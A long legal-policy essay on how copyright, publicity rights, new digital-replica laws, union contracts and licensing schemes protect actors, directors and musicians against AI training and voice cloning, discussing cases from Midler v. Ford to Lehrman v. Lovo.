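Bette Midler, whom Fischer lists among the brief's supporters, won the best-known American case about an imitated voice. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted her to sing "Do You Want to Dance", a song from her first album, in a car commercial, but her manager said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a backup singer for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording and told her to imitate it as closely as possible. Friends of Hedwig who heard the commercial thought it was Midler.

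In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Judge Noonan explained for the Ninth Circuit why most of the obvious claims were unavailable to Midler. She couldn't object to the use of the song, because the agency had a licence from the copyright holder, or to the use of her recording, because the commercial didn't contain it. California's publicity statute protected a person's voice, but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. Unfair competition didn't apply either, because Midler didn't make television commercials and so wasn't competing with the people who had imitated her.

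Midler's remaining claim was based on California's judge-made right in one's own identity. The court sent it to trial, and Noonan asked why the agency had gone to such trouble to imitate Midler if her voice had no value. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

Federal copyright law threatened Midler's case because it overrides state claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Nancy Sinatra had lost on those grounds in 1970 after Goodyear used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with imitators. Midler's claim survived because it concerned her voice and not the song, and a voice "is not copyrightable". If judges had treated her voice as a copyrightable work, she might well have lost. Performers therefore have a good reason to keep their identity rights separate from copyright, even if "Your identity is your IP" works as a slogan.

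The court limited its decision to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Other famous musicians soon brought similar claims. Tom Waits won a case over an imitation of his voice in a corn-chip advertisement, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Carlos Santana had sued Miller Beer over imitation guitar playing and settled. An audiobook narrator whose name few listeners know would have a much harder time winning such a case.

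OpenAI has had a dispute similar to Midler's. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reports that Scarlett Johansson turned down the company's request to use her voice for an AI assistant. A ChatGPT voice called Sky still sounded a lot like her, and OpenAI withdrew it in 2024 after hearing from her lawyers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actor speaking naturally. If so, Johansson would have struggled to prove deliberate imitation. Copyright wouldn't have helped her either way.

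### Why actors and directors seldom own their films

An actor might claim copyright in her own performance, as Cindy Lee Garcia did. A producer paid her $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. He dubbed over her lines and used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an attack on the Prophet Mohammed. After the trailer spread on YouTube, a cleric called for the killing of everyone involved in the film, and Garcia received death threats.

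Garcia asked the courts to make Google remove the film, arguing that she owned the copyright in her five-second performance. Two of three appeal judges agreed with her, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed their decision. McKeown (2015) wrote for the majority in *Garcia v. Google* that the law didn't clearly support Garcia's claim, as it would have to for the court to order the film's removal. The Copyright Office treats a film as a single work and had refused to register her performance separately. Garcia also hadn't fixed the performance in a lasting form, since the film crew had recorded it.

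The judges worried about what would happen if she won. The *Lord of the Rings* films used 20,000 extras, and if each owned a separate copyright, a distributor would have to trace 20,000 sets of rights. McKeown noted that in big-budget films, contracts mostly settle who owns the copyright anyway. Performers usually agree that their contribution is a "work made for hire", so the law treats the company that commissioned it as the author.

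The Second Circuit agreed with this reasoning six weeks later, in a case about a director who never signed such a contract. Alex Merkin had agreed to direct a short film called *Heads Up* for $1,500. The production company, 16 Casa Duse, got a work-for-hire agreement from everyone else in the cast and crew. It sent Merkin several reminders about his, then started filming without it. When they fell out, Merkin kept the hard drive with the footage and registered the copyright in his own name.

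*16 Casa Duse, LLC v. Alex Merkin & Maurice A. Reichman* (Sack, 2015) held that a director's contribution to a film isn't a separate work with its own copyright. Merkin, the director, lost, and the company owned both the finished film and the raw footage. He had made many of the creative decisions on set, but the company had started the project, bought the rights to the screenplay, chosen the cast and crew, and signed the contracts with them.

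Sack acknowledged that a director can be the sole or joint author of a film in other circumstances, and a director who personally pays for a film may well own it. But under a standard studio contract, the studio owns the film. *Merkin* is the only one of the two rulings that binds Stein.

### What a win for the Times would give the studios

If Stein rules that OpenAI needed permission to train on books and articles, and other judges extend his reasoning to films, the studios could set the price for training on their films and collect the money, subject to any promises they had made to the cast and crew. Lionsgate made such a deal in September 2024, when it let Runway train a custom model on its film and television library.

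An actor in one of those films couldn't use copyright to stop the deal. She would still have her right of publicity, but that right is weaker against someone who copies the film than against someone who imitates her. In *In re Jackson*, the rapper Rick Ross sampled 50 Cent's "In Da Club" on a free mixtape. 50 Cent didn't own the recording, and the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode his claim over the use of his voice in it. An actor who objected only to the copying of her film for training could lose for a similar reason. She would have a much better case against a company that used the model to put her face in a new film.

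Newspaper reporters are in much the same position. The Times generally owns what its staff reporters write, so a ruling that training requires permission would let the Times, not its reporters, sell that permission. Novelists usually keep their copyrights, so they could sell permission themselves.

Christopher Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America, has made an argument that fits these facts better than the coalition's. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026) quotes his interview with Deadline on 7 November 2026, in which he said the guild was focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights". Directors don't own the films, but part of their income depends on what the studios do with them. Nolan complained that studios like to portray AI as a "Frankenstein's monster" for which they bear no responsibility.

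Nolan's approach depends on directors and studios wanting the same thing, and their interests only partly overlap. Neither wants AI companies to copy films without paying. But directors may need protection from a studio that wins the power to charge for training or trains its own model. According to The Trichordist, a musicians' advocacy blog, Nolan is also concerned about studios going too far in licensing films or using AI themselves.

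A studio's veto could still help actors in some cases, although they don't control that decision. If the studio refuses to license a film, the developer can't lawfully train on it, so the actors' faces and voices don't enter the model through that film.

### The cloned voices in Lehrman v. Lovo

In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired two New York voice actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, to record scripts. Sage's customer told her the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lehrman's customer told him the recordings were for academic research only. Sage earned $400 and Lehrman earned $1,200.

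The customers turned out to be from Lovo, which sells computer-generated voice-overs. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman". This is the actors' account, which the judge had to accept as true when deciding whether their claims could go ahead.

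Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, decided that some could. He sits in the same court as Stein.

| Claim | Outcome in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: Lovo played part of Sage's recording in promotions | Went ahead | Lovo used her actual recording for a purpose she hadn't licensed |
| Copyright: Lovo trained its model on the recordings | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint never explained what training involved |
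| Copyright: the model produced cloned voices | Dismissed | A new recording may imitate an old one |
| Copyright: Lovo helped customers infringe | Dismissed | The actors didn't show that any customer had copied their recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Went ahead | A recognisable digital clone counts as a person's "voice" |
| Breach of contract | Went ahead | Lovo's messages had promised much narrower uses |
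| New York consumer protection law | Went ahead | Lovo told customers they were getting full commercial rights |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were what the actors sold, not a brand that identified the seller |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo had advertised the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
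| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

Oetken wrote that the actors were essentially asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices", which the Copyright Act doesn't give anyone. Their claims over the clones themselves fared much better under the state's Civil Rights Law. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a blog post about the right of publicity (ROP), interprets the decision in much the same way.

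Lovo's main defence to the Civil Rights claim was that New York's 2021 law on digital replicas of dead people implied that the older law didn't cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had said in 2018, in Lindsay Lohan's case against a video game company, that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently.

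This claim may also help performers whom *Midler* doesn't cover, because New York's statute doesn't require the person to be famous. But they must sue within one year, which is short for someone who may not know about the clone. Oetken thought each new clip might restart that period, since Lovo's software kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices.

The copyright claim over training is the one most relevant to the OpenAI case, and it was never resolved. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. That September, Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked Oetken to dismiss the revised claim. The actors argued in their reply brief, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), that Lovo had infringed their copyrights while training its model and had affected the market for their recordings.

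Lovo then went bankrupt, and Oetken halted the case in late May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The company estimated its assets at about $245,000, so the actors may not collect much even if they win.

### New laws on digital replicas

The main proposal in Congress is the NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. It would let people across the country sue over realistic digital copies of their face or voice that they hadn't authorised. In July 2025 the law firm Sheppard Mullin noted that the Copyright Office saw an "urgent need" for federal protection. The bill had apparently still not passed by 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department's filing in the OpenAI case described protection against replicas as something for Congress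 to consider.

The bill mainly targets replicas and products designed to make them. It wouldn't generally require a developer to ask an actor's permission before training a model on her films. Teaching a model what she looks like wouldn't break the law, so long as nobody used the model to produce an unauthorised replica of her.

New York's Civil Rights Law already protects living people, and that protection will extend to voice clones if other judges follow Oetken. A 2021 addition to the law covers digital replicas of the dead. Another statute, in effect since January 2025, covers contract terms that let a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul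 signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers.

The contract statute could help an actor who signed away her voice without realising it, and whose contract therefore contradicts her entry in the Foundation's registry. But it won't help much if her lawyer agreed to the terms on her behalf.

British performers have fewer legal options because English law has no general right of publicity. Blanchett and other signatories called for one in an open letter dated 30 November 2026, which the actors' union Equity addressed to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. The other signatories include Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and Emma Thompson. The A.V. Club reports 5,000 signatories, fewer than Bryant does.

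The letter calls for "rights over our personality" for everyone, not just performers. These rights would cover voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. The letter mentions sexualised videos of women and deepfakes of politicians as well as the threat to actors' livelihoods.

Like the coalition, the signatories complain about works and likenesses together, and they accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works". But they ask the government for a new right to protect likenesses, which is more realistic than expecting copyright to do it. Deciding what the right covers will be the difficult part. A right over mannerisms could cause trouble for impressionists and for actors who play real people. Limiting it to "malicious" replicas, the letter's stated target, would protect most of these performers, but Parliament would have to define "malicious".

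### When one copy takes both

The coalition's best reply is that an AI company copies works and likenesses together. An audiobook contains an author's text, a publisher's recording and a narrator's voice, and a developer that downloads it gets all three. In Lehrman and Sage's case, the same few recordings led to both a copyright claim over training and a Civil Rights claim over the clones. Performers can reasonably see this as one wrong, even if their lawyers have to divide it into separate claims.

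On this view, the principle of consent extends beyond any one statute. Copyright and the right of publicity each forbid certain uses without permission, and the coalition can argue that they rest on the same idea. It can also argue that if a developer already has to find out who owns a film, it could check at the same time whether the people in it object. That is reasonable for a film with six actors, but for *The Lord of the Rings* the developer would have to check with 20,000 extras, which is the same problem that worried the judges in *Garcia*.

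This is persuasive as a moral argument, and it makes a good case for a single registry. But Stein can do very little with it, because the models in his case were trained on text rather than on faces or voices. The nearest equivalent is probably a writer's name, when someone asks ChatGPT for a story in the manner of George R.R. Martin. The Trichordist raises a similar question about asking for a film that looks like Nolan's. It concedes that whether this violates any right of his is a separate question from copyright, and nobody has asked Stein to decide that question for Martin.

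He also can't count an actor's loss of control over her face as market harm, which concerns only the copyrighted work. *Garcia* is a harsh example of how strictly judges can apply this kind of limit. Garcia feared for her life, and the court held that this wasn't the kind of harm copyright exists to prevent. McKeown relied partly on a Second Circuit decision about J.D. Salinger, under which the relevant harm is to a party's legal interests.

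But Stein could avoid making things worse for performers. Fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement, so a ruling for OpenAI wouldn't entitle anyone to clone Blanchett's voice. He could say so in a sentence and limit his reasoning to models that learn from text, and OpenAI would have little reason to object. This would help performers because AI companies will cite his ruling in later cases about films or recordings.

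## Individual consent, payment or collective bargaining

The creative groups that filed briefs in October agree that AI companies should stop using people's work for free, but disagree about what should happen instead. The Foundation wants each person to decide, the talent agency WME wants companies to buy licences, and the unions want something for members who own no copyright. Much of the disagreement is about whether creators should be able to refuse the use of their work or only charge for it. The music business has decades of experience with licences that an owner can't refuse.

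### Saying no or sending a bill

Lawyers usually describe this choice in terms from a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take or use something must get the owner's agreement, at a price the owner accepts. Houses are protected this way, so a stranger can't move in without the owner's agreement, even by paying a fair rent. Under a liability rule, someone can take or use the thing without asking but must pay a price that a court or agency sets, as when a government takes land for a road.

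Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants to make a park out of land with 1,000 separate owners. Even if the park is worth more to the town than the land is to its owners, the sale can fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a higher price. A liability rule lets the town take the land without every owner's agreement and pay a price set by a court, but the court has to guess how much the land is worth to owners who may be attached to it.

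Their argument implies that if licensing is "impossible" because AI developers can't bargain with millions of owners, that is a reason to let developers use the works without asking, but not without paying. To avoid paying, OpenAI and Microsoft need their main argument, about the purpose of training. The companies could reply that sending small sums to millions of people is also expensive, but a developer can pay one lump sum to a collecting body, which can find the owners later.

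Stein can't create a licensing scheme like that, because it would take an act of Congress. If OpenAI lost, he could achieve part of the same result by awarding money and declining to order the company to stop.

### What the groups want instead

The Foundation's position is close to a pure property rule, since one of the three choices in its registry is "prohibited", which applies no matter how much the company offers to pay. The best argument for this is that money doesn't make up for every unwanted use. If an actor would never appear in a gambling advertisement, the standard fee for one doesn't compensate her, and no agency could work out what would. But individual consent has the same problem as the town's park whenever many people contribute to one work, and it leaves each person to bargain alone.

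According to Fischer, WME's official position is that AI use of creative material shouldn't be stopped, "but that it should be licensed". This suits clients who want to earn money from AI, and it suits the agency, which earns nothing when a client refuses. But the position doesn't rule out compulsory licences, so a law that forced every owner to accept a fixed fee would fit WME's words. WME presumably wants negotiated licences, because negotiating is an agent's job. It also matters who grants the licence, which for most films is the studio rather than WME's client.

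Book publishers were more explicit about negotiation. In a brief quoted by Albanese, the Association of American Publishers, the Copyright Clearance Center and two other groups object to "replacing negotiated exchange with uncompensated use". The Center, whose photocopying licences were a factor in the *Texaco* decision, sells permissions on behalf of many publishers, so owners can keep the right to refuse without answering every request themselves.

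SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two Writers Guilds filed together, saying they were defending the livelihoods of more than 250,000 workers. Phillips reports in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* that they accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people". They told Stein that the harm extends beyond the news companies to "the countless professionals behind the work".

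A union can bargain for people whom no AI company would bother to contact individually. Antitrust law also allows employees to negotiate together, while freelance novelists who agreed on a minimum price for training could face a price-fixing claim. But even if Stein rules that training needs permission, the unions will still have to win a share of the licence fees from the studios and publishers.

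### Licences that musicians can't refuse

The music groups' brief came from the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association, ASCAP and BMI, among others. Between them, they have worked under nearly every arrangement a legislator might consider for AI.

Since 1909, US law has let anyone record their own version of a song once its owner has allowed a first recording to come out. The songwriter can't refuse, but the new performer must pay a rate that the government sets, now about 13 cents for each copy sold.

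Songwriters and publishers join ASCAP and BMI voluntarily, and each organisation sells bars, broadcasters and streaming services a single licence for its whole catalogue. But under antitrust settlements dating from 1941, both must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge in Manhattan sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Owners who join to make licensing easier can therefore lose the right to refuse. Some large publishers later tried to keep their digital rights out of ASCAP's catalogue so that they could bargain with the internet radio service Pandora themselves, but the Second Circuit held in 2015 that ASCAP's settlement didn't allow this.

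These systems work at scale. A café can play millions of songs without having to track down the songwriters. But the systems are much worse at finding the people who should be paid. Congress authorised the Mechanical Licensing Collective to handle songwriters' streaming royalties. When it started work in 2021, streaming services handed over $424 million in past royalties that they hadn't matched to owners. Web pages have much worse ownership records than songs do.

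This history hasn't made owners keen on a compulsory licence for AI. Most of those who answered the Copyright Office's questions about such a licence opposed it, largely because they expected the price to be too low. The music groups' March brief in the publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic focused on market harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA and more file amicus brief backing music publishers against Anthropic*.

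The Copyright Office recommended in 2025 that the government let the licensing market develop without intervention. It suggested considering extended collective licensing, which several Nordic countries use, if the market failed for a particular kind of work. A collective that represents many owners could then also license the works of owners who never joined, unless they opted out. This would cover the anonymous film reviewer whom no developer can find, but she might never learn that she was owed money.

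### One film with forty actors

Suppose a developer wants to train a video model on a film owned by one studio, with one director and forty actors, six of them in leading roles. The example leaves out the writers and composers a real film would have. The table compares the developer's position under the current union contracts and under several possible rules.

| Rule | Who can refuse | Who is paid | Agreements the developer needs |
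|---|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Licence from the copyright owner | The studio | The studio, which shares what its contracts require | 1 |
| Licence under the 2026 union contracts | The studio | The studio, and others if talks with their unions produce a payment | 1 |
| Licence with a union veto and a fixed share | The studio and both unions | The studio, the director and the actors | 1, once the studio has settled with both unions |
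| Individual consent | The studio and every actor, perhaps the director | Anyone who makes payment a condition | 41 or 42 |
| Voluntary collective licence | The studio, by not joining | The studio, and others if the collective's rules include them | 1 for the whole catalogue |
| Compulsory licence | Nobody | Whoever the law names | None, though the developer must report its use and pay |

Individual consent is by far the hardest option for the developer. If the studio has agreed and each of the forty actors is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all forty agree is about 13%. If each is 99% likely to agree, the chance is about 67%. A registry makes it easier to ask forty people, but any one of them can still block the film's use.

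The last actor to sign could in theory demand most of what the film is worth to the developer. But the developer would probably choose another film, and the thirty-nine actors who had agreed would get nothing. The developer might instead cut the scenes of the actor who refused, which is easy if that actor plays a waiter with two lines but unworkable if the actor is the lead.

The Foundation's standard covers people's identities and their works. This director neither appears in the film nor owns it, so on a strict reading the director has no veto, even though the waiter does. The Foundation could give directors a say because they made the film, but then it would need to explain why the editor and the cinematographer don't get one.

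A union veto would reduce the number of negotiations by letting the majority decide, but an actor who voted against allowing AI training could still end up in the training data.

A compulsory licence takes away everybody's veto, but it might pay the actors more reliably than a studio would. The law on American digital radio, a useful model, gives half the royalty to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured performers and 5% to backing musicians and singers. If Congress copied that division for films and the fee for this one was $1,000, the studio would get $500, each of the six leads would get $75, and the other thirty-four actors would get about $1.47 each. The director would get nothing unless Congress added a share for directors.

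Digital radio pays performers tiny sums, but it pays their share directly, so a record label can't keep it to recover an advance. When a studio negotiates its own licence, the actors' share depends on their contracts.

### Why refusing is easier for a star

An actor's right to refuse is worth about as much as she can get by threatening to use it. If a studio can't finance a film without Blanchett and she objects to a clause about AI, it will probably drop the clause or pay her a lot to accept it. If an unknown actor objects, the studio can hire someone else. She would lose about $1,300 for a day's work to avoid a clause that may never affect her. Most actors in her position would sign, giving the studio their written consent at no extra cost.

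*Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes a June 2026 open letter from musicians' organisations. The organisations complained that musicians already under contract were getting letters telling them that their label or publisher would include them in AI deals unless they objected, and that new artists were finding broad AI clauses in contracts they couldn't negotiate. The organisations asked companies to commit publicly to "No default opt-ins" and "No forced AI clauses", and to use nobody's work, voice or likeness without meaningful consent, fair pay and full transparency.

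The letter is awkward for the coalition's brief because the musicians were complaining about the kind of deals that show training licences are workable. Record companies and publishers were making these deals, and the musicians said they had no real say in them. The Music Artists Coalition, which signed the letter, also supports the Foundation. Artists can consistently want both licences and consent, but a court could accept these deals as evidence that licensing works, even though many of the artists involved never chose them.

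The musicians want the right to refuse as well as the right to be paid. They say an artist should be able to turn AI down without financial or professional penalty, and that companies should explain how to withdraw consent later. Withdrawal would be hard to honour once a developer has trained a model. The penalty would be hard to prove, since a label can sign a different singer without giving a reason. The ban on default opt-ins would also rule out extended collective licensing, at least for anyone who hadn't joined the collective.

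Unions deal with the problem by setting minimum terms that no member can sign away. If every actor at the audition is bound by the same minimum, none can win the part by accepting less. Calabresi and Melamed's third category, inalienability, covers things the law won't let people sell even when they want to. A union minimum is a partial form of inalienability, because the actor can sell, but not below a certain price.

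SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract required informed consent and payment for AI replicas of performers. The union's members approved a stronger version in June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to the *Summer 2026* issue of its magazine (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes.

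Under the old contract, producers could negotiate any price for using a replica the performer already had. They must now pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments actors receive when a production is reused) wherever a live performance would have earned them. The minimum matters little to stars, who would have charged far more anyway. Producers will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica in films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. They can't use a replica to replace a striking actor if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused the work.

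Performers have weaker protection against pressure during hiring. A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but doesn't have to volunteer it. The Association of Talent Agents lists no rule against hiring someone else if a performer refuses. According to DLA Piper (2025), the union's 2025 commercials contract requires producers who plan to make or use a replica to give 48 hours' notice before a performer's work begins, or less for late bookings. That gives performers time to call their agent or the union, but refusing is realistic only for those who can afford to lose the job.

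The 2026 contract also covers wholly synthetic performers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers said they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". Individual consent can't help here, because a synthetic performer that resembles nobody in particular takes work from actors without using anyone's identity.

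### What the unions have won on training

The unions have won much less on training than on replicas. If a studio licenses actors' performances to an outside company for AI training, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The actors get no veto or guaranteed payment.

The clause also applies only when the studio is paid for the licence and the AI system is commercial and open to the public. A studio that trained its own model wouldn't have to give notice under it. Lionsgate's deal with Runway for a custom model might not have required notice either.

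Screenwriters and directors have similar terms. Studios must tell the Writers Guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial system, and the Guild can ask to discuss it, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that this covers both scripts and the films or shows made from them. The Guild also reserves the right to argue that training on its members' scripts is already prohibited. The directors' new contract also adds transparency about training licences, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*.

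These terms are modest, but a union needs notice of a deal before it can ask for a share. The unions also bargained before anyone knew whether studios had a legal right to charge for training. After the 2023 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA told members it could return to the subject "if the courts and copyright office find training requires consent". A ruling against OpenAI would strengthen SAG-AFTRA's case for a share, but the actors' contract runs until 30 June 2030 and the WGA contract until 1 May that year. Unless the studios agree to reopen the contracts, the unions may have to wait more than three years to bargain for a share.
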